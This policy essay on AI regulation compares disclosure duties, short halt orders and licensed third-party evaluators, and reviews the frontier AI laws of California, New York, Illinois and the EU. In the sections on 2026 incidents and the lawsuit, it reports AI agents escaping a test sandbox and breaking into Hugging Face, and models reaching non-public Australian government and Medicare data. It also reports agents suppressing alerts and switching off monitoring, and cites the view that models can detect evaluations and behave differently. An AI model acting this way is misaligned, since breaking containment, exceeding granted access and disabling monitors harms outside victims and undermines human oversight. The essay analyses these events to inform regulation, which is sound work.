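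Outsiders did sometimes use the inventory. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that house prices fell by 2 to 3 percent in affected areas after power plants and other polluters were added to it in 1998. Bui thinks disclosure most likely reduced pollution through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. The data were poor. Companies reported their own releases, the public could not verify them, and the government checked about 50 plants.

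*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveys research on consumer credit, medical consent, contracts and many other fields, and concludes that mandated disclosure regularly fails. It argues that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies assemble and present it honestly, and readers find it, understand it and use it well. Lawmakers also like disclosure because it is easy to pass, so it can displace a better remedy. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

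The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notices that companies give people facing unfamiliar choices, such as the page of loan terms given to a borrower. The readers of a 60-page AI safety framework would be evaluators, journalists, rival engineers and government lawyers, who read such documents for a living, rather than ordinary chatbot users.

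### Which conditions carry over to AI

AI lacks some of what made the water reports useful. Suppliers used established tests to compare their water with about 90 legal limits, and they broke the law if they exceeded one. The reports supplemented those limits. AI companies mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, so a company can comply with a disclosure law by reporting that it has met a low standard. Water violations were also common enough to count. Fewer minor AI incidents might show that safety is improving, but they could not establish that a catastrophe had become less likely.

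The idea that a company learns by measuring applies better to AI. *Are management-based regulations effective?* examines rules that 14 states adopted in the 1990s, which required factories to review their own processes and write plans to reduce the risk from toxic chemicals. This requirement resembles a duty to write an AI safety framework. Data on just over 31,000 plants indicate a measurable improvement in environmental performance. Regulators did not set production methods or release levels, so they had little discretion to abuse.

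Verification is harder for AI than for water or chemicals, because a model may react to being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can remedy secrecy about a simple system, such as a statistical sentencing tool, but stops working once a model can detect an evaluation and change its behaviour. Even full access to the model's weights and training records would not solve this. Rost presents this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six cases. If it is right, it weakens the case for licensing just as much, because regulators would rely on the same tests when granting licences.

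### What AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Voluntary openness among AI companies has not lasted. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored near the middle. The index attributes this to a shared incentive to avoid low scores but not to seek high ones. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure effort. The index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it is evidence of what companies do without a mandate. It suggests that drafters can't count on competition or reputation to keep disclosure going.

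The first big test of reporting came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox meant to isolate them during tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

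A licence for release would not have prevented this. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the attack involved GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that it had not released. The case supports Anderljung and colleagues' argument for regulating development as well as release. But a development licence would have helped only if officials had inspected the sandbox and found a weakness that OpenAI's engineers had missed or ignored.

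A reporting deadline would not have helped much either. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced the incident the next day, well within the 15 days SB 53 allows after discovery. The damaging delay was the week before OpenAI knew, which only better monitoring could have shortened. It is also doubtful that SB 53 required a report. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight.

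Reporting was slower in Australia. According to the California complaint, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI learned in August that its models had reached data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. A three-day limit would have forced an earlier report, but a 15-day limit would have done so only if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August. A state law would not necessarily have helped the Australians, since a report to an office in California does not warn the Australian government. Disclosure rules therefore need a separate duty to notify anyone harmed, including victims abroad.

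OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from the company itself, and most of the incidents may have been harmless. If OpenAI had been required to report every escape from a test environment, however minor, the state could have followed the count as it grew and perhaps had a reason to examine the sandbox before July.

As news reports describe it, the lawsuit makes two claims, based on public nuisance and California's general law against unfair competition, which covers misleading statements, rather than on the disclosure law. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's view that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Public promises can therefore create legal risk even without a special AI statute. The state also wants a court to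 order changes and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies may matter more than the penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The claims were unproven when Bonta filed them, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI's complaint points to a real difficulty with disclosure. Bonta's case draws on the company's own publications, including its October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A drafter can reduce this incentive by making the duty the same for every large developer and by treating a prompt, complete report as a reason to lower a penalty. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then avoid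 any penalty for carelessness by reporting on time.

### A short power to stop a model

A power to halt a model for a limited time falls between disclosure and licensing. Companies would not need prior permission, but if a report revealed one of a stated list of imminent dangers, officials could order the company to stop training, running or releasing that model for, say, 30 days. The order would then lapse unless a court extended it. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, are of this kind.

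The power to issue a 30-day halt order is less attractive to capture than a licensing power, mainly because an agency can't use it to block a product by doing nothing. Under licensing, an agency can keep an incumbent's rival off the market by not processing its application. To halt a product, it has to issue an order and give reasons that a judge will read. The statute should bar a second order on the same evidence, because otherwise the agency could easily stretch 30 days into a year through renewals. Officials would still fear blame and might halt products too readily, but each mistake would delay a product by a month rather than keep it off the market for good.

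An agency friendly to the industry may never use its power to order a halt. A more serious limitation is that officials can only halt what they know about. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, so an order in July could have stopped similar tests but not that attack. An order also cannot recall weights that a company has already published. If a company intends to publish a model's weights, the statute could require it to submit the test results a few weeks beforehand, so that officials have time to seek an order before publication.

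## Making outside evaluators independent of the companies they check

Disclosure duties and short halt orders only work if someone outside the company can tell whether its reports are true. Ball doubts that a legislature would pay for officials to do all the checking themselves. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have support from both parties, yet the agency has outdated computer systems and too little money to do the job properly. Private evaluators could raise their own funds and hire engineers at market salaries, but much of their money is likely to come from the companies they check.

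### Testing, auditing and judging adequacy

People use "evaluation" for three jobs. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help someone make pathogens, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60 percent. A tester runs the test and reports that the model scored 65 percent. An auditor checks the company's records to see whether it ran the test before release and then added the safeguards. Someone judging adequacy asks whether 60 percent is a sensible cutoff, whether the test measures anything a terrorist would need, and whether the safeguards work.

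A company can pass the audit with a worthless framework. If it had written 95 percent into the framework instead of 60, the same model would need no safeguards and the auditor would have nothing to report. *Regulatory Markets* finds this weakness in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A business following the standard must document its objectives and log how its systems behave, but it measures all of this against its own policies.

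Testing is the easiest of the three jobs to check, because a second tester can repeat it. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. Two honest testers using the same questions should get similar results. However, a model could meet this standard and still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

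Judgements of adequacy are much harder to check. Two honest experts may disagree about the cutoff, so it is difficult to tell a lenient judgement from a sincere one. Judging adequacy is also the job closest to what a licensing agency would do, so most of the worries about agency discretion apply to whoever does it. A legislature that wants to avoid this discretion can ask only for audits, provided that the statute lists what a framework must contain.

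### Three plans for licensed evaluators

Hadfield and Clark want to require companies to buy regulation from a private supplier. They first circulated the plan in 2019, then revised it in a 2023 preprint and again for the 2026 journal version.

1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
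3. Each AI company must hire one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements for its clients and monitors them. The government may also authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government audits the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they must all achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark don't expect governments to develop the technology of regulation themselves, so they hope the prospect of profit will attract investors and engineers to it.

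Their most detailed example is biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts then licenses companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel decides what counts as high confidence and revises that standard as the science improves. The panel probably needs this discretion at first, since nobody has a reliable measure of the risk. But it would have about as much discretion as the agencies that public-choice critics complain about, and companies would have strong reason to lobby it.

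Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer is protected from tort liability, meaning civil claims for compensation, when a customer misuses its model to hurt someone. The developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.

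Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone. If a fraudster phones thousands of people, his victims can't sue the phone company. Ball also expects injured people to sue whichever company has the most money, even if a smaller firm built the faulty product on top of that company's model. But the protection doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its model, including a model that escapes from a secure environment and attacks outsiders. So a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a tort suit over the attack on Hugging Face.

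He would also accept weaker protection, though fewer developers might then sign up. The law could limit the protection to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million of damage, or presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, campaigns for a similar plan and calls the evaluators independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed IVOs compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists protection from tort suits among the possible rewards. The FRONTIER Act would license such verifiers at the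 federal level.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the standard? | Government sets the outcome, private regulators the methods | Private bodies | Government sets the outcome, verifiers the methods |
| What does a company gain? | Permission to operate in the market | Protection from suits over customer misuse | A trusted signal, legal clarity and perhaps protection from suits |
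| What happens to a lax evaluator? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and all its clients lose their protection | It can lose its licence |

### The objection that capture moves to the evaluator

In all of these plans, a company can choose among competing evaluators. A sceptic will say this only moves capture from the agency to the evaluator, and may make capture easier. A private evaluator may lose a client if the company dislikes its findings, whereas a government official would keep her salary.

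*Regulatory Markets* acknowledges the danger but argues that government will watch the results, that rival evaluators will have a reason to expose one another's cheating, and that officials will find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. The last argument is a good one for AI tools in banking or hiring, but it hardly applies to frontier developers. There are only a handful of them, so the government might end up overseeing as many evaluators as developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry of two or three companies could not sustain much competition among its regulators.

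Ball's main safeguard is a shared penalty. If the commission revokes a lax private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. Ball would also limit industry influence within the private bodies. Staff might have to sell any shares in AI companies, people who recently worked in the industry could not sit on the boards, and the statute could cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. The commission itself would have no general power to make rules, a limit meant to keep it from acquiring new missions.

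Competition helps against pressure from professions that AI threatens. Under Ball's plan, a teachers' union would have to persuade several private bodies instead of one regulator, and a developer could leave any that gave in. But a developer could also leave an evaluator that it finds too strict about pathogens.

Fathom relies on the power to revoke licences. It also wants government to have more ways to make a company fix a known gap before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers. This is a reason to trust its own motives, but it doesn't settle who would pay the verifiers.

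Companies could also capture the officials who license evaluators. Hadfield and Clark imagine a company that wants to sell in a country where its chosen regulator has no licence. The company lobbies that country to accept the regulator instead of hiring a second one. A similar campaign inside one country could get a friendly evaluator licensed or a strict one excluded.

Even honest overseers need money and staff. Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after US aviation officials had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems. Before the crashes, government inspectors had reported that oversight was inadequate and underfunded. Private evaluators reduce the technical work that officials must do, but officials still have to know enough to notice when an evaluator has done it badly.

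### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The factories chose the auditors and paid them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on whether different arrangements would produce more honest measurements.

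The sample was all 473 factories in two heavily polluted regions that were eligible for an audit. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest as they were. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
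- An independent technical agency made follow-up visits, known as back-checks, to a random sample of factories. It measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For particulate pollution, they reported that about 7 percent of factories broke the limit, while the back-checks showed that about 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

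3ie, an organisation that funds studies of development programmes, calls this the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation. Random selection makes it far stronger evidence than a comparison between countries or industries with different rules. But all of the four changes except the bonus took effect together, so a drafter with the budget for only two can't learn from the experiment which to keep.

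The Gujarat reforms may work less well in AI. Auditors there had to report one number truthfully, a factory chimney's emissions, which could be measured and compared with a legal limit. The reforms should carry over fairly well to repeatable model tests and audits of company records. They would help much less with judgements of adequacy, because a second expert can disagree with the first without showing that the first was dishonest.

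Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost every week, so a back-check two weeks later might examine a different model. The statute would have to require developers to keep the exact version that the evaluator tested, along with any software that affected the results.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Then the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Because they switched at different times, researchers can compare them.

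*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examined 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While investors still paid Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds where Standard & Poor's had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those that would bring larger fees. This wasn't a randomised trial, and higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, but the pattern is what one would expect if payment affected the agency's judgement.

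The same agencies later gave high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008, probably in part because the issuers paid them. *Regulatory Markets* emphasises instead that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that no public body formally oversaw them. An agency therefore risked little by pleasing its clients. *Both eyes open* uses the episode to warn that an evaluator may miss new risks if it has stopped investing in better methods. All of these conditions could be present in AI, where developers might pay their evaluators, the evaluators might face no penalty for mistakes, and the danger might be new.

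### When leniency pays

A worked example shows how much an evaluator stands to gain from leniency, and which reforms would change that. The figures are invented.

An evaluator has found a serious fault in a client's model. The client is worth $20 million to the evaluator and has a 50 percent chance of leaving if the report is adverse, so an honest report has an expected cost of $10 million. A lenient report carries a 10 percent chance that officials will find out and revoke the evaluator's licence, which is worth $60 million, so its expected cost is $6 million. A purely self-interested evaluator will therefore be lenient.

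Officials must raise the chance of detection above 10/60, or about 17 percent, to make honesty the better choice. In general, if an honest evaluator loses a client worth F with probability a, and its licence is worth V, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of detection exceeds aF/V.

Random assignment and pooled fees reduce a, the chance of losing the client's business, because a client that neither picks nor pays the evaluator can't take its business elsewhere. It might still complain to whoever runs the pool. The next table is based on the assumptions that these two reforms together lower a to 5 percent and that back-checks raise the chance of detection to 30 percent.

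| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | $10 million | $6 million | Leniency |
| The company chooses and pays, with back-checks | $10 million | $18 million | Honesty |
| Random assignment and pooled fees | $1 million | $6 million | Honesty |
| Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks | $1 million | $18 million | Honesty |

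The table, in which either reform seems to be enough, leaves out the cost of doing the work. If a thorough test costs $6 million more than a superficial one, an evaluator on a fixed fee could save that amount by barely looking at the model and reporting that it found nothing. Under random assignment and pooled fees, honest work would then cost the evaluator $7 million and the superficial report $6 million, so pooled fees alone would no longer be enough. They remove the reason to please the client, but someone still has to check the work. Adding back-checks raises the cost of the superficial report to $18 million, which makes honest work the less expensive choice again.

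Random assignment and pooled fees also depend on each other. A developer that pays its evaluator directly can dispute the bill or delay payment, even if it didn't choose the evaluator. If a pool pays but the developer still chooses, the developer can pick someone more agreeable next year. Both reforms will fail if the developer can offer the evaluator other consulting work or offer jobs to the evaluator's staff. The statute should therefore bar evaluators from doing other business with any developer they might have to check, and make their senior staff wait before joining one.

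### A market with only a few clients

The $60 million licence in the example is worth the same as three clients at $20 million each. If an evaluator has n equally valuable clients and nothing else to lose, the detection rate needed to keep it honest is a/n. If a is 50 percent, an evaluator with ten clients stays honest once the detection rate passes 5 percent, because dishonesty would risk all ten clients to please one. The threshold is about 17 percent with three clients and 50 percent with one.

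This is a serious problem for frontier AI. If five developers share two evaluators, each evaluator has two or three clients. If officials licensed five evaluators, each would have one client on average, and officials would have to catch half of all lenient reports. So the competition that Hadfield and Clark, Ball, and Fathom all want could make evaluators less independent, at least while companies choose their own evaluators.

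Reputation may strengthen an evaluator's incentive to be lenient. In a small industry, every developer will hear about a harsh report. If each of an evaluator's three clients then has a 50 percent chance of leaving, an honest report costs it $30 million on average instead of $10 million, and officials must detect half of all lenient reports to deter them. Careful developers might prefer a strict evaluator because their customers trust it, but an evaluator can't be sure of this when it writes a report.

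Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are only two evaluators, because doing so would give the other a monopoly. If they revoke it in only half the cases they detect, the expected cost of leniency in the original example falls from $6 million to $3 million, and the necessary detection rate doubles to about 33 percent. Ball's shared penalty has a similar drawback. It gives developers a reason to avoid lax evaluators, but revoking one licence could expose several innocent companies to lawsuits, and all of them would lobby against the revocation. Ball calls it a blunt instrument, for use only after serious misconduct. Smaller penalties, such as fines, a temporary ban on new clients or the loss of fees, would be easier to impose.

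With so few developers, assigning evaluators at random from a common pool looks much better than letting developers choose them. If the chance of losing business falls to 5 percent, even an evaluator that depends on one client stays honest once the chance of detection passes 5 percent, leaving aside the cost of the work. The law could fund the pool with a levy on every covered developer, set by a formula so that neither a company nor an annual budget vote could cut it off. However, evaluators would compete less on price, and developers would find it harder to escape an incompetent one. The law could let a developer request a second evaluation, provided that both reports went to the government.

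Ball expects philanthropy could fund private bodies, which would keep them from depending on developers. But donors may have strong views about AI too, and an evaluator that hopes for another grant has an incentive to find what its donor expects.

### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

A pool has to decide what to pay evaluators for. *Both eyes open* uses a game-theory model to show why bounties, which pay evaluators for each problem they find, may fail.

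In the model, each evaluator first decides whether to spend money on good detection methods. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and may reach the market first. Some companies act safely only if the evaluator has paid for good detection methods.

Suppose good methods cost the evaluator 1 unit and catch 60 percent of unsafe companies, while poor methods cost nothing and catch none. The government offers 1.2 units. If it pays this as a bounty for catching unsafe companies, an evaluator using good methods deters the conditional companies from acting unsafely and has nobody to catch. It loses the 1 unit it spent, while an evaluator using poor methods breaks even. Evaluators therefore learn to use poor methods, and companies learn that they can be unsafe without being caught.

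The paper recommends "vigilant incentives". The government always pays the 1.2 units, but takes the money back if the evaluator missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. A good evaluator facing conditional companies now makes a profit of 0.2, while a poor one misses the unsafe behaviour, loses the payment and ends with nothing. In simulations of this scheme, many evaluators choose good methods, and companies behave more safely where it matters.

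In the model, a single public regulator that is as good as this kind of market at detecting unsafe behaviour deters more of it, but also slows down more companies whose speed would benefit society. Evaluators in the market stop investing when they can't change what companies do, which the paper treats as a useful check on excess regulation. The case for avoiding excess regulation is much weaker if an AI disaster would mostly harm outsiders.

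These results depend on assumptions that don't fit frontier AI well. The simulations have 50 evaluators and 50 companies, and the government has some way to discover what an evaluator missed. The model also leaves out capture, which the paper doesn't claim to solve. In the example, the good evaluator's advantage is only 0.2 units, so an evaluator could do better by using poor methods if a company offered it a favour worth more than that. *Both eyes open* warns that such rewards might outweigh anything the government offers when the prize for being first to market is large.

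The distinction between bounties and vigilant incentives is still useful. A pool could hold back a third of each fee for three years, then pay it unless a back-check or a real incident had revealed a fault that a competent evaluator would have found. The Gujarat bonus was a vigilant incentive because it rewarded accuracy whether or not the factory was breaking the rules. Officials should also be careful about ranking evaluators by how many problems they report. *Both eyes open* points out that this works like a bounty and tempts evaluators to exaggerate.

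### The promises of September 2026

AI companies have started to promise outside checks without waiting for a law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

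The White House followed with an accord on 29 September. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Companies now have someone in Washington to answer to, but the appointment doesn't by itself put an auditor inside any of them.

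An embedded evaluator could see much more than one that receives a finished model a week before release. It might notice a weak test environment before an agent escaped from it. But a company that invites an evaluator in can also ask it to leave. A volunteer has no government licence to lose, so the $60 million penalty in the earlier example doesn't apply, and only the evaluator's reputation and conscience keep it honest. An evaluator that takes no fee may still worry about losing access to the next model. If a company that signed the accord also picks and pays its auditor, the company will be in much the same position as a Gujarat factory before the experiment.

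Each contract will show how much these promises are worth. It should state who can end the arrangement, whether the evaluator can publish without the company's approval, and whether the evaluator can take an urgent concern straight to the government. A legislature could strengthen these arrangements while keeping them voluntary by requiring any developer that dismisses an evaluator to publish its reasons, together with the evaluator's account. US securities rules already require something similar of listed companies that change their accountants.

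## Checking the laws already enacted

Two AI laws with nearly identical definitions can give officials very different powers. Five questions help a reader find the clauses that matter for capture:

1. What expires or comes up for review, and what happens if nobody acts?
2. What may the agency decide alone, and in which direction?
3. Does a company need permission before it trains or releases a model?
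4. What must companies disclose, and who can check it?
5. Who picks, pays and licenses the evaluator?

Three US states have laws for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, came later and reuse most of California's definitions. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

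They also share a closed list of harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. It would be hard for an agency to use this list to police bias or a school curriculum, which Ball feared could happen under SB 1047.

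### What California removed between SB 1047 and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. The final version of SB 1047 had replaced the Frontier Model Division in Ball's story with a nine-member board, but it still gave officials much more to do than SB 53 does.

| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as enacted |
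|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | A new Board of Frontier Models | None; the existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use third parties |
| Computing thresholds | The Government Operations Agency would set them from 2027, with the board's approval | Fixed until the legislature changes them |
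| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

The agency could have raised or lowered SB 1047's computing thresholds, but not the cost floors of $100 million for a new model and $10 million for a fine-tuned one. These floors would have excluded most cheaply adapted models, including most of those a school might use. The final bill was therefore less open to expansion than the version Ball criticised.

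SB 53 went further and gave the agency no power to change the thresholds. Under section 22757.14, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature must adopt any update. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise definitions by regulation, and one would have required audits from 2030. Both provisions were removed before Newsom signed the bill.

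Public-choice critics might welcome these changes, but the people who made them gave other reasons. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists the annual recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness", which suggests a concern with keeping the law up to date rather than with limiting agency discretion.

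### Expiry dates, reviews and their defaults

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149 of 2024) is the clearest example of an AI law with an expiry date. It took effect on 1 May 2024 with a repeal date of 1 May 2025, but in 2025 the legislature passed SB 332, which postponed the repeal to 1 July 2027. The act mainly deals with consumer protection. It requires businesses to tell people in certain situations that they are dealing with generative AI, and it lets a state office relax rules for companies testing AI products.

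One year was too short a trial, since legislators had to decide on renewal before the office had completed a year of work. In the same session that they changed the expiry date, they also passed SB 226, which narrowed the disclosure duties. Utah may therefore have had some of the second look that Gersen hoped for, though legislators might have passed SB 226 even if the existing law had no expiry date.

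SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI provisions of the Illinois act (Sections 1 to 35) have no expiry date. Illinois legislators do use such dates elsewhere. In the public-records law that the act amends, the exemption for licence-plate camera data expires on 1 July 2028.

The three states rely on reviews instead. California's annual review covers only the definitions. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first review as due on 1 January 2027 and gives no end date for the series. The New York office that runs the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any changes it recommends to the act (section 1422(7)), and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must do the same from 2029 (Section 15(g)). Unlike Senator Kennedy's 1979 bill, none of the three states' laws requires a vote on the recommendations, so if legislators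 ignore a report, the law continues unchanged.

New York and Illinois also let the agency that administers the law review it, although that agency has an interest in keeping its own powers. California's Department of Technology is in a better position to review SB 53 objectively, because other officials receive the reports and enforce the law.

The EU AI Act has a longer schedule of reviews. Under Article 112, the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, it must evaluate its own AI Office and assess whether the law's supervision system needs strengthening. By August 2029, and every four years after, it must report on the whole law, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. The Commission proposes amendments if it finds them necessary, but the law stays in force either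 way.

Article 97 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend parts of the law through "delegated acts" for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on this power nine months before the term ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the term ends. The first deadline for objecting is around 1 May 2029.

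Article 97 has the opposite default to a sunset clause, although it looks like one. If Parliament and the Council were so divided that they reached a decision about the Commission's power only one time in five, the Commission would keep that power at least 80 percent of the time. Under a true sunset clause, it would lose the power at least that often.

The EU's term also adds little to legislators' existing control. The European Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time, and a delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The term mostly guarantees a report and a deadline for reviewing it. A US federal drafter could not copy the arrangement directly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself.

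A critic worried about capture would prefer a true sunset here, since some delegated acts can widen the law's coverage. But if the Commission's power to adopt them lapsed, the EU's computing threshold would also stay at its last level. Renewal by default makes sense for someone who worries more about an outdated threshold than about capture of the Commission.

An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, changed the EU law before any review did. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before many duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. It postponed those duties to December 2027, and duties for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. This supports Kysar's point that legislatures can amend permanent laws, though for the companies concerned, a 16-month delay has much the same effect as a temporary repeal.

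The Commission had proposed that the duties could start earlier if it decided the supporting technical standards were ready. That would have given the Commission control over the timing and given companies a reason to argue that the standards needed more work. Fixed dates avoid this problem, although legislators can postpone them again.

### What officials can change without the legislature

California's law gives officials the least discretion of the three frontier laws. When the Department of Technology recommends a new definition, it must consider similar federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These sensible criteria would make a self-serving recommendation easier to spot. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's,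 but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. It must withdraw that acceptance if the rule later falls short.

A drawback of this restraint is that the threshold may go out of date. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 3.5 × 10^25 operations two years after SB 53 took effect. The department can recommend a lower threshold every January, but legislators have no duty to respond.

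Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the original text would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has much more detailed duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking power it gives the Department of Financial Services as broad.

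Section 1429 lets a new office within that department write rules to implement the act. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The statute sets the computing and revenue thresholds, so the office cannot extend the law to new companies, but it can ask more of those already covered. Its discretion is mostly to require more disclosure. That risk seems tolerable because reports cost a large developer little, although detailed new requirements could be used to put pressure on a company.

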